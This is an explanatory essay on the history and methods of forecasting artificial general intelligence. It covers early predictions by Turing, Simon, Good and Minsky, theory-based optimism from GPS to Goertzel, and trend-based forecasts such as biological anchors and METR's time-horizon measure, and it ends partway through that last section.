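# Optimism About Artificial General Intelligence: When It Is Justified and When It Is Naive

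## What an AGI forecast claims and what the early ones said

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. A program built for a single job, like playing chess, does not qualify, however well it does that job. Researchers have forecast machines of roughly this kind since 1950, before the field of AI had a name, and the early predicted dates passed without any being built. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, notes that some leaders of the most advanced AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, while the latest large survey of AI researchers points to the middle of the century. "Optimism" in this dispute means expecting AGI soon, whether or not its arrival would be good for people.

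### Possible, near, and by a known method

An optimist about AGI may be claiming that it is possible, that it is near, or that an existing method will achieve it. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel in 1961 that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But nobody could describe the brain in enough detail to do this, and Shannon suspected that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Two years later he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came. These remarks appear in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Shannon accepted that AGI was possible but doubted that it was near or that existing methods would achieve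 it. A forecaster can also predict a date for AGI by extending a trend in computing power, without having a view on how the machine will work.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, so *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions by type. It separates timelines, which give dates, from plans, which hold that a certain program of work will succeed, and from arguments that AI is impossible. Mixing up these types leads to bad inferences. For example, a good reply to a supposed proof that machines cannot think removes an obstacle to believing in AGI, but it gives no reason to expect AGI in ten years rather than three hundred.

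### What a forecast has to specify

A claim that AGI is near needs a definition and a date before anyone can check it. It also needs a probability, because a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance should lose less credit when it fails to happen than one who gave it 95%. Many forecasts lack at least one of these. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and the first obstacle was that their wording was often too imprecise to judge.

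With AGI the definition causes most of the trouble. Sarma and colleagues collect the ones in use, among them these:

| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI carries out most professions at least as well as a typical person; in another version, it outperforms people at every task |
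| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas, such as reasoning and memory |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for "full automation of labor", a similar-sounding milestone. Even with the definition fixed, changing how the survey framed its question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Some forecasters also date the first system with the ability, while others date its wide use or its effects on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major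 effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Two forecasts from 2026 show the range of care. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a recurring survey of AI experts, of people with strong forecasting records and of the public. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out, the panel's spring round counted as AGI only a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

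- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

This is a demanding standard, largely because of the word "every". A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fall short if it could not do one desk job. The survey counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has. The median expert predicted 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A footnote to the same publication describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires greater skill but omits the limit on cost.

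The State of AI Report is an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich. He presented the latest edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), on October 8, and *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists its nine forecasts for the year ahead. Eight describe an event, such as a US state law requiring businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The team's own rule should have excluded it, since every prediction must have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", according to the page on its grading method (State of AI Report, 2026). A threshold decided the grade of one prediction from the year before, that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents. Agents did start to shop, but the team found no evidence of any retailer reaching 5% and recorded a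 miss.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compared the two and concluded that nobody will be able to grade the State of AI forecast. At the end of 2027 some readers will say that AGI is here, others that it is far off, and no fact will settle the disagreement. A forecaster torn between two definitions can give a date for each, so Lee is too generous in suggesting that leaving AGI undefined might be honest. Lee's reasons are that experts agree on no definition, that a strict one pushes the date back, and that a loose one lets the forecaster declare victory today.

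### The predictions of 1950 to 1970

By this standard the oldest forecast is one of the better ones. Alan Turing (1950) described the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The 70% is part of the test, and he gave no odds on the forecast itself. Five minutes of passable conversation is also a much lower bar than AGI. Turing expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he described. Ordinary personal computers had more than that by 2000, but no program had passed the test. He presented all this as conjecture, which he argued does no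 harm if the author labels it as such. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction by Jack Copeland to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, said the paper was meant less as philosophy than as "propaganda".

The proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", gave no date for a thinking machine. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in 1955. They wanted ten people to work for two months on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and it expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these. Armstrong and colleagues find that the plan looked sound in 1955 but turned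 out very wrong, because every task on the list proved much harder than the organizers thought and was still unfinished in 2014. Taken literally, the proposal promised only progress on at least one of the tasks. Still, McCarthy recalled in 2006, in a remark Muehlhauser quotes, that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

Dates came with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs. Simon delivered their joint talk in 1957, and they published it the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four things they expected within ten years:

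1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

They also predicted that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They based this on the pace of research and on a few early programs that found proofs, told letters apart, played checkers or composed music. This was their only claim that amounted to AGI, and they gave no year for it, only "a visible future".

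By the 1967 deadline, no computer was chess champion or had proved an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The other two predictions are hard to score because Simon and Newell never specified which critics would judge the music or how to count theories in psychology.

Some colleagues objected at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND as Newell did, replied in March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). Bellman's *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered aspiring prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, took Bellman to be calling their forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge. Simon never backed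 down, and in Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. They have held up fairly well as a list of what computers would eventually do, but their dates were wrong.

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because Simon expected people, in the same passage, to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But a worker who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, so Simon's modest economic forecast does not narrow his technical claim that machines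 would be able to do any work. That claim was wrong. According to the AI historian Daniel Crevier, the intelligent machine seemed no closer by the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closest to giving explicit probabilities. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, before the century ended. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962. None of these machines arrived on time.

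Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast period ended in the 1990s, when programs played superb chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation.

A bolder quotation usually appears beside that one. In *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". There is evidence to support his denial, though denials after a failed prediction deserve some suspicion. Muehlhauser found that Darrach misspelled the name of the robot the article was about,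 called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said that other quotations were imaginary too. The matter isn't settled, because no copy of Minsky's long written rebuttal has been found, but the quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast.

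### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Four men made nearly all of these predictions: Turing, Simon (with Newell), Good and Minsky. Muehlhauser concludes that the founders were optimistic, most of all between 1956 and 1973, but that popular accounts exaggerate their optimism and many of their contemporaries did not share it. Shannon is the clearest example of a contemporary who did not, and another is John Pierce of Bell Labs, who spoke at the same 1961 panel. When McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false", Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Minsky offered to bet, without giving a date, that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

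It is harder to tell how typical Shannon and Pierce were. The great majority of early AI papers contain no timeline, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write their doubts down. The first known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Short timelines were therefore a minority view by then, though the first disappointments had already come and may have changed some minds.

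Those disappointments led to the first "AI winter", a period in which funding and confidence collapse after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. In 1966 a US advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the US defense research agency cut back at about the same time. Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders, and the industry grew from a few million dollars to billions by 1988. The phrase "AI winter" dates from this boom, when senior researchers used it at a 1984 panel to warn of the consequences of inflated expectations. The second winter came a few years later,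 as companies gave up on expert systems that were expensive to maintain and the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Only the first winter was punishment for predicting human-level machines, though people often describe both that way. Investors in the 1980s had overrated a commercial product, and Muehlhauser reports that one search for published forecasts of human-level AI found just three from 1971 to 1992, all of them extrapolations of computing power.

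## Optimism based on a theory of the mind

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell based their 1957 forecasts on the pace of research and on their belief that they had begun to find out how thinking works. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the published version of Simon's talk, Simon and Newell (1958) announced "the elements of a theory" of how people solve problems for which no reliable procedure exists. Theory-based optimists like them expect AGI soon because they believe somebody has found the main principle of intelligence. If they are right, only engineering remains, such as adding knowledge and waiting for bigger computers, and engineers can predict when such work will be finished.

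### The General Problem Solver

Newell traced his conviction to a seminar at RAND in September 1954, where Oliver Selfridge described a program that learned to recognize letters. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) reports that Newell always called this his "conversion experience". Selfridge's system was primitive but it ran, and Newell saw at once that people could build intelligent systems far more complex than any that existed. By the summer of 1956 he, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw had a program that found proofs in elementary logic.

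A year later Newell and Simon studied the record of a single person thinking aloud while solving logic problems. From it they extracted a method they called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference between them.
2. Recall an operator (an action) that experience has shown to reduce differences of that kind.
3. Apply it. If something stands in the way, make removing the obstacle a new goal and start again from step 1 for that goal.
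4. Repeat until no difference remains.

In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) illustrated the method with simple equations such as 7X + 3 = 2X + 13. A program could solve this by trying one number after another. Means-ends analysis instead compares the equation with the form of a solution, which has X alone on the left and a number on the right. The right side has an unwanted 2X, so the program subtracts 2X from both sides and gets 5X + 3 = 13. It then subtracts the unwanted 3 to get 5X = 10 and divides by 5 to get X = 2. Each step removes one difference, and the program never has to undo a step.

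The General Problem Solver (GPS) was a program built around this method. It looked like a theory of thinking in general because the method was separate from the subject matter. Unlike a chess program, GPS could work on logic, algebra or puzzles once someone gave it a way to represent the problem, a set of operators, and information about which operators reduce which differences. Simon adds that the team found ways for GPS to learn some of this information itself.

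Simon gave the 1957 talk in November, a few months after he and Newell had worked out means-ends analysis. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, they distinguish well-structured problems, which can be put in numbers and solved by a known procedure, from those that cannot, such as an executive's search for the right words for a sick-leave policy. They conceded that most important decisions are ill-structured and that successful programs for such problems were "still very few". But they held that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone. They based their forecast that machines would come to handle the full range of human problems on this claim.

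GPS went on to solve short proofs and puzzles. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied it to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. It did not progress from these to problems of practical size, and one reason is arithmetic. When several operators look promising the program has to try each of them, and each leads to a new situation with several more options. With B options at every step and a solution D steps long, there are B to the power D paths:

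| Options per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 95 trillion | 931 million trillion |
| 3 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | 206 trillion |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |

At a million paths per second, a computer could check every path through 10 steps, with five options at each step, in ten seconds. Twenty steps would take three years, and 30 steps about 30 million years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times as fast gets only about four steps further in the same time.

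Means-ends analysis was supposed to deal with this by discarding unpromising options, and it does help. The table shows that cutting five options to three makes a 20-step problem manageable, but at 30 steps the number of paths is again in the hundreds of trillions. Newell and Simon acknowledged this limit by 1976. They wrote that, except in very orderly problems such as algebra, selecting better options leaves the explosion "only postponed", and they classed means-ends analysis among the "weak methods" that a system falls back on when it lacks knowledge. They pointed out that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while programs examined up to a million. The grandmasters' skill therefore lay mostly in knowing which branches to ignore, and GPS had no general way to acquire that knowledge.

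GPS had another weakness that greater speed would not have fixed. A person had to describe each problem in a form the program could use, and this was often the hard part. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) examines this difficulty. Nine years later, Newell and Simon still considered it a frontier research question how a system could produce such a description itself. The executive with the sick-leave policy has no list of operators to start from, so GPS never handled the ill-structured problems that the 1957 talk was about.

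James Lighthill reached a similar verdict from outside the field. His survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), names one general cause for the field's disappointments, the failure to recognize this "combinatorial explosion". He found that programs succeeded only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. DENDRAL, for example, used chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He wrote that general problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that research into the general mechanisms of intelligence had clear aims of its own. Those aims are a good reason to fund the research, but they do not support the forecasts.

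Pessimists also drew wrong conclusions from the arithmetic of search. Lighthill thought that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the end of the century postal services had machines that read handwritten addresses. Even Newell and Simon had come to regard brute-force search as a much less promising route to good chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 21 years later by examining about 200 million positions a second. The table shows how the number of paths grows, but not how deep a search a given task requires.

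### Kurzweil's pattern recognizers

Ray Kurzweil, who invented machines that read printed text and recognize speech, based his theory on pattern recognition. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million copies of one basic unit, a group of roughly 100 nerve cells that recognizes a single pattern. The units form a hierarchy. Units that recognize two slanting strokes and a crossbar activate the unit for A, and the units for A, P, P, L and E activate the unit for "apple". Signals also travel down the hierarchy. After A-P-P-L, the "apple" unit makes the E unit easier to trigger, so even a smudged E can activate it. Kurzweil thought that the same mechanism, many levels higher, recognizes a joke or an ironic remark.

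This theory is appealing because it makes the job smaller. Stolyarov's sympathetic *Review of Ray Kurzweil's “How to Create a Mind”* stresses that engineers would not have to copy the brain in every detail. They could build one recognizer, repeat it, and let the hierarchy learn. Kurzweil had predicted dates before the book, mainly by extrapolating the growth of computer power. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) contains notes on a talk in which he explained why people could be confident that AI would pass Turing's test within a quarter of a century. The year he usually gives is 2029. The theory of the cortex was meant to answer the obvious objection that fast computers are no use if nobody knows what to program into them.

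Kurzweil's argument from the genome has the same purpose. The human genome contains about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying two bits, for a total of roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain's inborn design, which on this estimate takes up about 25 million bytes, less than many commercial programs. A brain has trillions of connections, so most of its detail must come from repeating simple plans and from learning.

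The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument in 2010 after reading a press summary of one of Kurzweil's talks. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which covers the exchange, reports that Kurzweil had predicted a working computer model of the brain's functions by 2030. Myers objected that the genome codes for proteins and is not a blueprint of the brain. He argued that a brain results only when those proteins fold, cells interact and an embryo develops in a particular environment, so anyone deriving a brain from the genome would have to simulate all of that. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He expected researchers to learn how the brain works from studies of single neurons, scans of connections and many other methods, and had cited the genome only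 to show that the brain's design has limited complexity.

Kurzweil is right that Myers answered a different claim, and his upper limit is useful against anyone who thinks a mind needs trillions of lines of code. But the limit doesn't support a date, because a short program can take a very long time to find. There are 2 to the power 200 million possible programs of 25 million bytes, which is more than enough for the explosion that defeated GPS. Vice's *Here's Your Ray Kurzweil Grain of Salt* quotes a review in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch gives a good test case, the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has 302 nerve cells, and neuroscientists still could not explain how they work together. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 25 million bytes before compression, which is the same as Kurzweil's figure for the design of the human brain.

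Other critics criticized Kurzweil's theory of pattern recognition. The philosopher Colin McGinn, quoted at second hand in Interweave Consulting's *How to Create a Mind* (2015), called it "obviously false" that pattern recognition is the key to mental phenomena. He argued that it might describe perception, but that someone remembering an absent friend or imagining a holiday has no stimulus to recognize. A letter to The New York Review of Books about McGinn's review added that brains and computers may both recognize patterns but do so differently. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in *The New Yorker*, found the theory less original than Kurzweil made it sound and complained that Kurzweil had barely tested it against what psychologists know about human thought. Ari Schulman, in a review that The New Atlantis excerpts, considered it a minor variation on the ideas behind Kurzweil's text-recognition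 systems of decades earlier.

Schulman's objection is the most damaging, because the theory had been tested in those systems for a long time, and they read text well but showed no sign of turning into minds. Kurzweil could defend the theory with the anatomical evidence in his book, which cites the neuroscientist Henry Markram's finding that cortical cells form small groups of a few dozen, and brain scans that show the wiring laid out in a regular grid. Both results fit a cortex made of repeated units, but neither shows what the units do, so they don't answer Marcus's objection.

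Kurzweil's deadline of 2029 has not passed. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade an earlier set of his predictions, which turned out to be surprisingly good, although his own grading was very inaccurate. If he is right about 2029, his theory will deserve only part of the credit. The programs that now converse fluently are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and nobody derived them from his 300 million recognizers or the statistical models he proposed for them. They do learn patterns at many levels, as he expected, and their pattern learning has gone much further in language and reasoning than McGinn's "obviously false" would suggest. But McGinn was writing about what human thought is, and a machine that gets the same results another way does not refute him.

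### Hawkins's cortex and Markram's simulation

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, published a similar theory eight years before Kurzweil. *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with Sandra Blakeslee, starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether a region handles sight, touch or language. Mountcastle inferred that every region carries out the same basic operation. Hawkins proposed that this operation is prediction from memory. The cortex stores sequences of past experience and constantly predicts what comes next. A person notices a new doorknob because the hand feels something the cortex did not predict. In the revised theory he presented in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), about 150,000 cortical columns, each a thin cylinder of cells, learn their own models of objects and in effect vote on what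 the person is seeing or touching.

Hawkins was more definite about how intelligent machines would be built than about when. He expected truly intelligent machines to come from copying the principles of the cortex, and he thought AI that ignored the brain would stay shallow. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to prove it. Numenta's software was used to detect unusual events in streams of data, such as a failing computer server, but the large advances in vision, speech and language came from neural networks that borrow very little from cortical anatomy. This record counts heavily against his prediction about method. It counts less against his theory as neuroscience, because a correct account of the cortex is not necessarily the quickest way to build a useful machine.

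Markram relied on detailed simulation instead of a principle, and did not claim to know how intelligence works. His Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, set out to simulate brain tissue cell by cell, including each neuron's electrical behavior and connections. He assumed that an accurate enough simulation would behave like a brain whether or not its builders understood it, and that they could then study it to learn how intelligence works. In a 2009 talk he said it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years".

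Kurzweil defended a related view that year, replying to the philosopher David Chalmers that engineering a simulated brain would let people understand intelligence (The New Atlantis, 2009). The magazine's reporter asked why copying something at a very low level should reveal its higher-level structure. Research on the roundworm suggests that it may not. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between its nerve cells in 1986, but they could not determine from the map alone how strong each connection was or how the cells produced the worm's behavior.

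In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research programs to receive about a billion euros each over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow aims and its management. After an independent review, the project replaced its leadership and moved away from simulating a whole human brain. In 2015 Markram's group published its most detailed reconstruction, about 31,000 neurons from a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. The project ended in 2023, four years after the date by which Markram had said a human brain could be simulated. It left brain atlases, software and shared computing facilities that are useful to researchers, but no simulated human brain.

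### Goertzel's many parts

Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who popularized the term AGI, was as optimistic as any of these men about how soon it would arrive, but he did not believe that a single principle explains intelligence. His position is clearest in an exchange over Kurzweil's earlier book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The "singularity" is the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change becomes too fast to follow. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, argued in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) that Kurzweil had not made his case, because better hardware and better brain scans, even if both keep improving exponentially, do not explain how anyone will produce intelligence.

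Goertzel replied to Kurzweil and McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He agreed with McDermott that Kurzweil had no proof, but he thought AGI within a few decades only had to be plausible, not proven, to justify working on it seriously. He also thought Kurzweil relied too heavily on copying the brain. Goertzel wanted to design a mind from what computer scientists and psychologists already knew, have it control a character in a virtual world, and teach it language there, much as a child learns it.

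The design has separate parts for different kinds of knowledge. One reasons about facts under uncertainty, another learns procedures by evolving small programs, and another selects what deserves attention. Each method by itself runs into the combinatorial explosion, as GPS did. Goertzel's central idea, which he calls cognitive synergy, is that when one method gets stuck, another should be able to narrow its options. For example, the reasoning part could rule out most of the programs that the learning part would otherwise have to try.

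Goertzel's best-known forecast is the title of a 2006 talk, "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try". In it he argued that Kurzweil's dates assume the world will go on putting its usual effort into AI, most of it spent on programs for narrow tasks. He thought the theory and the computers were nearly good enough, and that a well-funded team working directly on AGI could finish in about a decade. The fact that 2016 passed without AGI does not refute this forecast, because Goertzel can say that nobody funded his design on the scale he asked for. But this also means that the forecast could hardly be proved wrong, and a survey he co-wrote casts doubt on the importance he gave to funding. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI*, report that most of the experts they asked favored combining several techniques, as he did. The same experts doubted that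 massive funding would make much difference, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

Goertzel is still optimistic. In March 2024, The NESS (2024), the website of a New England skeptics' society, reported a talk in which he predicted a superintelligent AGI between 2027 and 2032. He expects large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to be one component of AGI, but not to become AGI by themselves. His newer date is based partly on the progress of systems that other people built by other methods, so it is not purely a forecast from his own theory.

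### From one part to the whole mind

The General Problem Solver was based on one person's logic exercises, and Kurzweil's recognizers were based on machines that read letters. Hawkins worked out his theory mainly for seeing and touching objects, and Markram had reconstructed a tiny piece of rat cortex. All of these projects had explained or reproduced something real, and the people behind them expected the same methods to work for the rest of the mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and later the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell each called this inference a fallacy.

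Extending a theory from a part to the whole is sometimes justified. Newton extended his from falling objects to planets, and he could check the result against orbits that astronomers had already measured. Researchers can test a theory of the mind in a similar way, by seeing whether the same mechanism handles a new kind of task without added knowledge specific to that task. GPS failed this test, by Lighthill's account and largely by Newell and Simon's. The systems based on Kurzweil's and Hawkins's ideas did well at particular jobs but never passed it, and Markram's simulation did not get far enough to be tested.

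Goertzel does not make this mistake, since he denies that any one part is enough. There is some evidence that parts can help one another as he says. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game with far more possible positions than chess. AlphaGo searched ahead, as Newell and Simon's programs had, but one neural network picked out the few moves worth considering and another evaluated positions without playing them out. Together they kept the search manageable. But Go is a well-structured problem, with fixed rules and a clear winner.

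Goertzel instead starts with a list of parts and infers that they will work together as a general mind. Newell took a similar path. After GPS, he looked for a design that could combine many abilities, and he spent his last decade on a system called Soar, which Simon's memoir describes as a next step and not a final answer. Soar has been in development since the early 1980s without becoming an AGI. Goertzel has also argued that a system that depends on synergy may show little of its ability until nearly all its parts are in place. This could be true, and it would explain why his prototypes have been unimpressive, but prototypes of a design that will never work would look the same. If he is right, early results also can't show how much work is left, which removes the usual basis for a schedule.

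## Optimism based on measured trends

Trend-based optimists choose a quantity that has risen steadily, such as computer speed or the length of task an AI can complete. They decide what value AGI would require and work out when the quantity will reach it. This method doesn't require Goertzel's list of parts or any other theory of the mind, and it produces a schedule that they can check against new measurements within months. The hard part is deciding the value AGI would require, which the first forecasters of this kind based on the brain.

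### Comparing computers with the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the one part of the nervous system he could compare with a working program. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of an image, ten times a second. Moravec's work on robot vision suggested that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second in total. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so in 1998 he put its power at 100 trillion instructions a second. Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had estimated 10 trillion and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

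The hardware arrived earlier than predicted. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2002, and a $700 graphics card did too by 2017. Neither was anything like a mind, because nobody had the software. Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10^16 calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He was too optimistic even about the hardware, since graphics cards at that price were still a few hundred times slower in standard arithmetic.

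Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, borrowed Kurzweil's argument about the growth of computing but put less weight on matching the brain. He reasoned that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, so learning algorithms that could use more of them would keep getting better, much as Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". At the end of 2009, Legg put the most likely year for human-level AGI at 2025 and the average of his estimates at 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. It is too early to judge this forecast, but he made it before neural networks had their first big successes, and it is close to the dates some laboratory leaders now give.

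Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful forecast based on the brain in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Each anchor is an amount of computation in nature that might be enough to train transformative AI. One of the smallest is the computation one human brain does while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 operations. The largest is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and assumed better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She then projected how much computing the best-funded project could buy as prices fell and budgets grew. Her median estimate for when it could buy enough was around 2050.

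Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AGI since the early 2000s, called this "the trick that never works" in a 2021 essay. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use computation in very different ways, so matching the brain's amount of computation is weak evidence of when AI will match its ability. How much computation a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and nobody knew what algorithms the first AGI would use. The range of the anchors supports his criticism. They differ by a factor of 10^17, so the date depends heavily on how they are weighted, which is a matter of judgment rather than biology. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the report was better for setting rough limits on the date than for picking a year, which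 is a reasonable defense, although most readers had wanted a specific year.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress has turned out to be her least accurate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, that rate cuts the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for halving every 30 months. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to 2040.

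### How METR measures a time horizon

Most trend-based forecasters now compare AI with people doing the same work, and leave the brain out of it. Their main source is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. They found it in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, was to say which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.
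2. They paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them, collecting over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the average time (the geometric mean) of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves.
3. They had each AI attempt every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.
4. For each AI they fitted a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon.

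The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons and found them four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour has a β of about 0.86. On this curve, it has a 36% chance of completing a ten-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 25-hour task, so its chance of success declines gradually beyond five hours.

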